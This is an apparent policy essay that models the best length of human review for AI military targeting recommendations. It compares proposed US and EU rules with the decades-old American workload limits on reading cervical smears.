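Suppose *m*(*t*) is exp(−*t*/30), so that a reviewer misses 37% of errors after 30 seconds and 14% after a minute. The AI is wrong in 5% of cases, each missed error adds 1,000 to the loss, and each second of delay adds 0.1. Without any review, the average loss is 50 per case. It falls to 28 with a 20-second review and is lowest, at 11.4, after 30 × ln(50/3), or about 84 seconds. By 150 seconds it has risen to 15.3, because the reviewer finds few further errors while the delay keeps adding to the loss.

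| AI wrong in | Cost of an error | Best review time | Catch rate | Errors let through per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 84 seconds | 94% | 3 |
| 0.5% | 1,000 | 15 seconds | 40% | 3 |
| 5% | 10,000 | 153 seconds | 99.4% | 0.3 |
| 0.5% | 10,000 | 84 seconds | 94% | 0.3 |

A more accurate system can therefore justify less review, and more harmful errors justify more. A tenfold change in either accuracy or harm changes the best review time by 69 seconds. In the first two rows, the AI becomes ten times as accurate but the same number of errors gets through, because the organisation uses the whole improvement to decide faster. That is the right choice if it has valued errors and delay correctly, but it would disappoint anyone who expected better AI to mean fewer wrong strikes.

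When the AI's error rate is uncertain, reviews should err on the long side, because underestimating the rate increases losses more than overestimating it. If an organisation believes the AI is wrong in 0.5% of cases and the true figure is 5%, its 15-second reviews lead to a loss of 31.5 per case instead of 11.4. If it believes the rate is 5% and the true figure is 0.5%, the loss is 8.7 instead of 4.5. The rate is often uncertain because it changes with conditions. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early tests Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that Maven's rate was only 30% in snow.

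More review time doesn't help if nothing in the file would expose the error, as when the only available record lists a school as a barracks. If half of all errors are of this kind, the best review time falls to 64 seconds, but the loss rises to 34. Newer evidence that exposed those errors would bring the loss back down to 11, which no change in review time could do.

An organisation can estimate its own curve by planting errors in cases and measuring how many reviewers catch in a given time. If they catch 63% in 30 seconds and 86% in 60, the curve above fits. The organisation should assign review times at random, because hard cases tend to get longer reviews in ordinary work. The estimated harm from delay should include the wait imposed on cases further back in the queue, and it need not be the same for every second. For a ship's crew, delay may do almost no harm until the last moment at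 which they can still hit an incoming missile, after which it may be fatal.

### Three rules for combining speed and accuracy

Few managers will calculate a loss for each decision, so they need a simpler rule, such as a weighted score. Suppose the headquarters in the scorecard gives itself a point for each percentage point of catch rate and deducts a point for each minute of latency. After it introduces the faster software, its score rises from 35 to 43. If it instead gives two points for each percentage point of catch rate, the score falls from 110 to 98. The software lowers the score whenever a percentage point of catch rate is worth more than 1.4 minutes of latency, so whoever chooses the weights decides whether the software counts as a success. Staff can also offset missed errors in the score by working faster, which is usually easier than catching more errors.

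A second rule sets a minimum catch rate, such as 80%, and counts latency only for teams that reach it, so speed can't make up for carelessness. In the loss model, an 80% catch rate takes 48 seconds of review. When the AI is wrong in 0.5% of cases, the loss is 5.8 per case, compared with 4.5 at the ideal review time. But if the AI turns out to be wrong in 5% of cases, the loss is 14.8, compared with 31.5 for a team that kept the review time that was ideal at 0.5%. The minimum therefore adds a small loss when the estimate of the AI's accuracy is right and prevents a much larger one when the estimate is far too high.

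Teams can reach the minimum dishonestly by seeding easy errors, running tests on quiet days or rejecting nearly everything. To prevent the last of these, the rule also needs a limit on wrongful rejections. Teams can also pass by luck. A team whose true catch rate is 75% has about a 23% chance of catching at least the 48 of 60 seeded errors needed to pass. If it takes a new test each month and reports its best result, it has a better than even chance of passing within three months. A stricter standard would require the bottom of the 95% interval to be above 80%, which means catching at least 55 of the 60.

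The third rule sorts cases into tiers by how much harm an error would do and whether anyone could undo it. One officer might approve a reconnaissance flight in seconds, because the aircraft can turn back. A strike on a building might need a recent image and a second reviewer. This gives more time to cases where errors would do more harm, but it rewards people for moving cases into a lower tier. An officer in a hurry can describe a building as a time-sensitive target, just as a hospital could excuse a slow pneumonia case by calling the diagnosis uncertain. Software can prevent some of this by setting the tier from facts such as the type of target. Someone outside the team should also audit a sample of cases in the lowest tier.

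The rules probably work best together, with tiers set first, then a minimum catch rate within each tier, and latency used to choose between arrangements that meet the minimum. The loss model can help set the minimum because people who use it have to state how bad they think an error is.

### The limit on cervical smears

For more than 30 years, American law has limited how fast people may read cervical smears, or Pap tests. A technician called a cytotechnologist searches a microscope slide with tens of thousands of cells for a few that look abnormal. Most slides are normal, so a technician who skims them and reports "negative" will usually be right.

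In November 1987 Walt Bogdanich reported in The Wall Street Journal that some high-volume laboratories paid technicians by the slide and let them read up to four times as many slides as experts recommended. Technicians missed cancers that doctors could have treated early, and some of the women died. Bogdanich won a Pulitzer Prize in 1988, and Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments the same year.

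Under the regulations that followed, nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours across all the laboratories where they work. Examining 100 slides must take at least eight hours, an average of 4.8 minutes each, and the limit falls in proportion for people who work fewer hours. Supervisors must set a personal limit for each technician based on accuracy and reassess it every six months. The regulations also state that the maximum "must not be employed as an individual's performance target", which guards against the problem Goodhart's law describes.

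A senior reviewer must rescreen at least 10% of the smears that technicians call negative before the laboratory reports the results. Some are chosen at random, and others come from women at high risk. Suppose a technician calls 10,000 smears negative in a year and is wrong about 50 of them. A random 10% would include about five of those errors. Rescreening therefore corrects only a small share of the errors. Five errors are also too few to judge one technician's accuracy, though they add up across a large laboratory.

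Technicians also take a yearly test on slides with known answers and need 90% to pass. This pass mark comes close to a required catch rate. But the test allows two hours for ten slides, or 12 minutes each, and the technicians know they are being tested.

Imaging software complicates the count. One widely used system picks out the 22 areas of a slide most likely to contain abnormal cells. Under federal guidance from 2010, a slide counts as half if the technician looks only at those areas, as one if the technician reads the whole slide by hand, and as one and a half if the technician does both. A technician who never looked beyond the selected areas could read 200 slides a day, at 2.4 minutes each. One who also read the whole slide in a fifth of cases could read about 142.

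This count reflects the extra work of a full reading, so a technician has less reason to rush it. But a technician close to the daily limit can still fit in more slides by skipping full readings. The maximum may also be too high. A task force of the American Society of Cytopathology later recommended that laboratories using such software average fewer than 70 slides a day by this count, because technicians found fewer abnormalities when they worked faster.

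It is hard to tell how many deaths the cap has prevented, because laboratories also began preparing slides better and testing for the virus that causes most cervical cancers. Smears also vary much less than military targets, which makes a single limit easier to justify. Still, the regulations show that a government can set legal limits on time and workload, enforce them for decades and adapt them when software takes over part of the search.

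### What current laws and proposals require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject its output and stop it. For systems that identify people remotely, such as by matching faces in a crowd, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Two people who each spend two seconds on a match would meet that requirement. The article sets no minimum review time, workload limit or catch rate.

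It also doesn't apply yet. The EU postponed the date for most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover to 2 August 2028. The Act excludes purely military systems.

The Pentagon's undefined standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" comes from Directive 3000.09, its 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons. The directive covers weapons, not software that recommends targets to people, and even the boundary between the two is disputed. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

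On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to remove unnecessary barriers to deploying AI rapidly and to update the directive within 90 days. His memorandum called for "maintaining rigorous oversight" but did not specify who should do it or how, according to Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026).

Several senators introduced bills on military AI at about the same time, and the Senate Armed Services Committee put parts of them into its draft of the annual defence bill. None of these bills specifies how long a person must spend reviewing a recommendation, how many they may review or what share of errors they must catch.

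| Rule or proposal | Time, workload or catch rate | Closest provision |
|---|---|---|
| US smear-screening rules | All three, the last through a yearly test | – |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | None | Two people confirm a biometric match |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | None | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| Senate committee's defence bill | None | Two tiers of human judgement, based on risk |
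| Schiff bill | None | Tests may check whether operators have enough time |
| Kelly bill | None | Benchmarks for how well people and machines perform together |
| Gillibrand bill | None | "Practical ability" to override or stop a system |
| Slotkin bill | None for reviewers | A limit on the AI's own error rate, for a waiver |

Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, comes closest to dealing with time. It provides that tests "may include" how operators respond, to ensure that they have enough time to exercise judgement and can reject recommendations. This testing is optional, and the bill doesn't define "enough". It does require systems to keep records of what operators did. If those records included times, an investigator could calculate how long each review took.

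Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* would give the Pentagon's testing director 18 months to publish standards that include benchmarks for "human-machine team performance". A minimum catch rate would fit well among those benchmarks. The bill would also require regular tests of how well operators identify targets without the AI, and let operators report inadequate interfaces without fear of reprisal. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for the testing director's office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

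Other senators rely on tiers. A U.S. Senate (2026) bill by Chris Coons and Jack Reed would sort systems by the level of human judgement needed to reduce the risk to life, and the committee adopted this approach with two tiers. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would put AI that recommends lethal targets in a high-consequence category. A very senior official would have to approve each such use in writing, and staff would need a procedure for sending uncertain outputs to someone else for further review. These tiers determine who approves a system and what it must be able to do, but not how long anyone looks at a case.

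The only numerical comparison is in Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill. It would let the defence secretary waive a ban on autonomous weapons that use lethal force without appropriate human judgement, but only if the system's error rate were no higher than that of human operators doing similar work. Early Maven would have failed this test on tanks. But the result depends on the chosen test conditions, and the test measures only the machine, so a system could pass even if the people who are supposed to check it miss nearly every mistake it makes. The committee's draft keeps the ban but drops the waiver.

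Just Security concludes that none of the proposals addresses the pace and scale of AI-enabled operations, and questions whether operators who must validate hundreds of recommendations under time pressure can exercise independent judgement. The House version of the defence bill would at least extend Directive 3000.09 to AI that recommends or materially influences decisions to use force, which would cover systems like Maven.

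The final text is not yet settled. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a bill the full House had passed with one that had only cleared the Senate committee. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include robust limits.

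Congress could require limits without publishing them. It could order the Pentagon to set a maximum number of cases per reviewer and a minimum catch rate for each tier, and to report both to the armed services committees in secret. Shoker and Dorsey argue in *Testing the Limits* that tests should cover the software, operators and command structure together, at the speed they work in practice. A catch rate measured in a slower demonstration would be of little use to the committees.

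### If the enemy is faster

The obvious danger of any such limit is that a side that takes 84 seconds to review a target may lose to one that takes five. Losing a war can cause far more deaths than a more careful process would prevent. The loss model supports this objection, because competition increases the loss from each second of delay. If that loss is 1 instead of 0.1, the best review time falls from 84 seconds to 15, and above about 1.7 it falls to zero. An enemy that knew the workload limit could also send out more decoys than the reviewers were allowed to examine. According to Just Security, the US military "tends to balk" at restrictions on pace or scale, which is not surprising given these risks.

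But the harm caused by delay varies greatly between targets. For incoming missiles, the senators have largely accepted the objection. Schiff would not require advance review for supervised systems that defend bases and ships against time-critical attacks, unless they operate over densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure. Kelly and Gillibrand also allow for such defences. An attack on a building, by contrast, can usually wait an hour for another check.

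Deciding how long to review a moving target is harder because the target may escape in the meantime. Suppose 1,000 vehicles marked as targets each stay within reach for ten minutes on average, and 50 of them are civilian. Another minute of review lets about 90 military and 5 civilian vehicles get away, but it also lets reviewers catch half of the remaining mistakes. The unit loses about 90 correct strikes and avoids about 27 wrong ones, so the extra minute is worthwhile if a wrong strike does more than 3.3 times as much harm as a correct one does good. Commanders fighting for their country's survival may reasonably put the ratio of harm to good lower than commanders who chose when to start a war.

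In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Marijan replies that military advantage is not the same as better decisions. She wants operators to have the time and authority to question the software's recommendations. A wrong strike also wastes a missile and leaves the real target intact, so speed is less of an advantage than it seems. This doesn't fully answer the objection, since an army that makes more mistakes can still win if it also hits far more of the right targets.

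A military would do better to make the checks faster than to cut them short. If better tools let reviewers find errors three times as quickly, the chance of missing an error after *t* seconds of review falls as exp(−*t*/10). With the same weights on delay and missed errors as before, the best review time drops from 84 seconds to 39, and the catch rate rises from 94% to 98%. Adding reviewers would also shorten the queue.

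The Pentagon may already have such a tool. Its centre for protecting civilians developed an AI assistant that reportedly cut the time needed to validate information about a target's civilian surroundings by 97% in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey object that saving time doesn't necessarily improve quality, and the figure doesn't show how many schools or clinics the assistant missed. The centre shrank from roughly 40 staff to nine during 2025. If the tool works, they argue, it could raise the legal standard, because armies would be expected to take precautions that were once too slow to be feasible.
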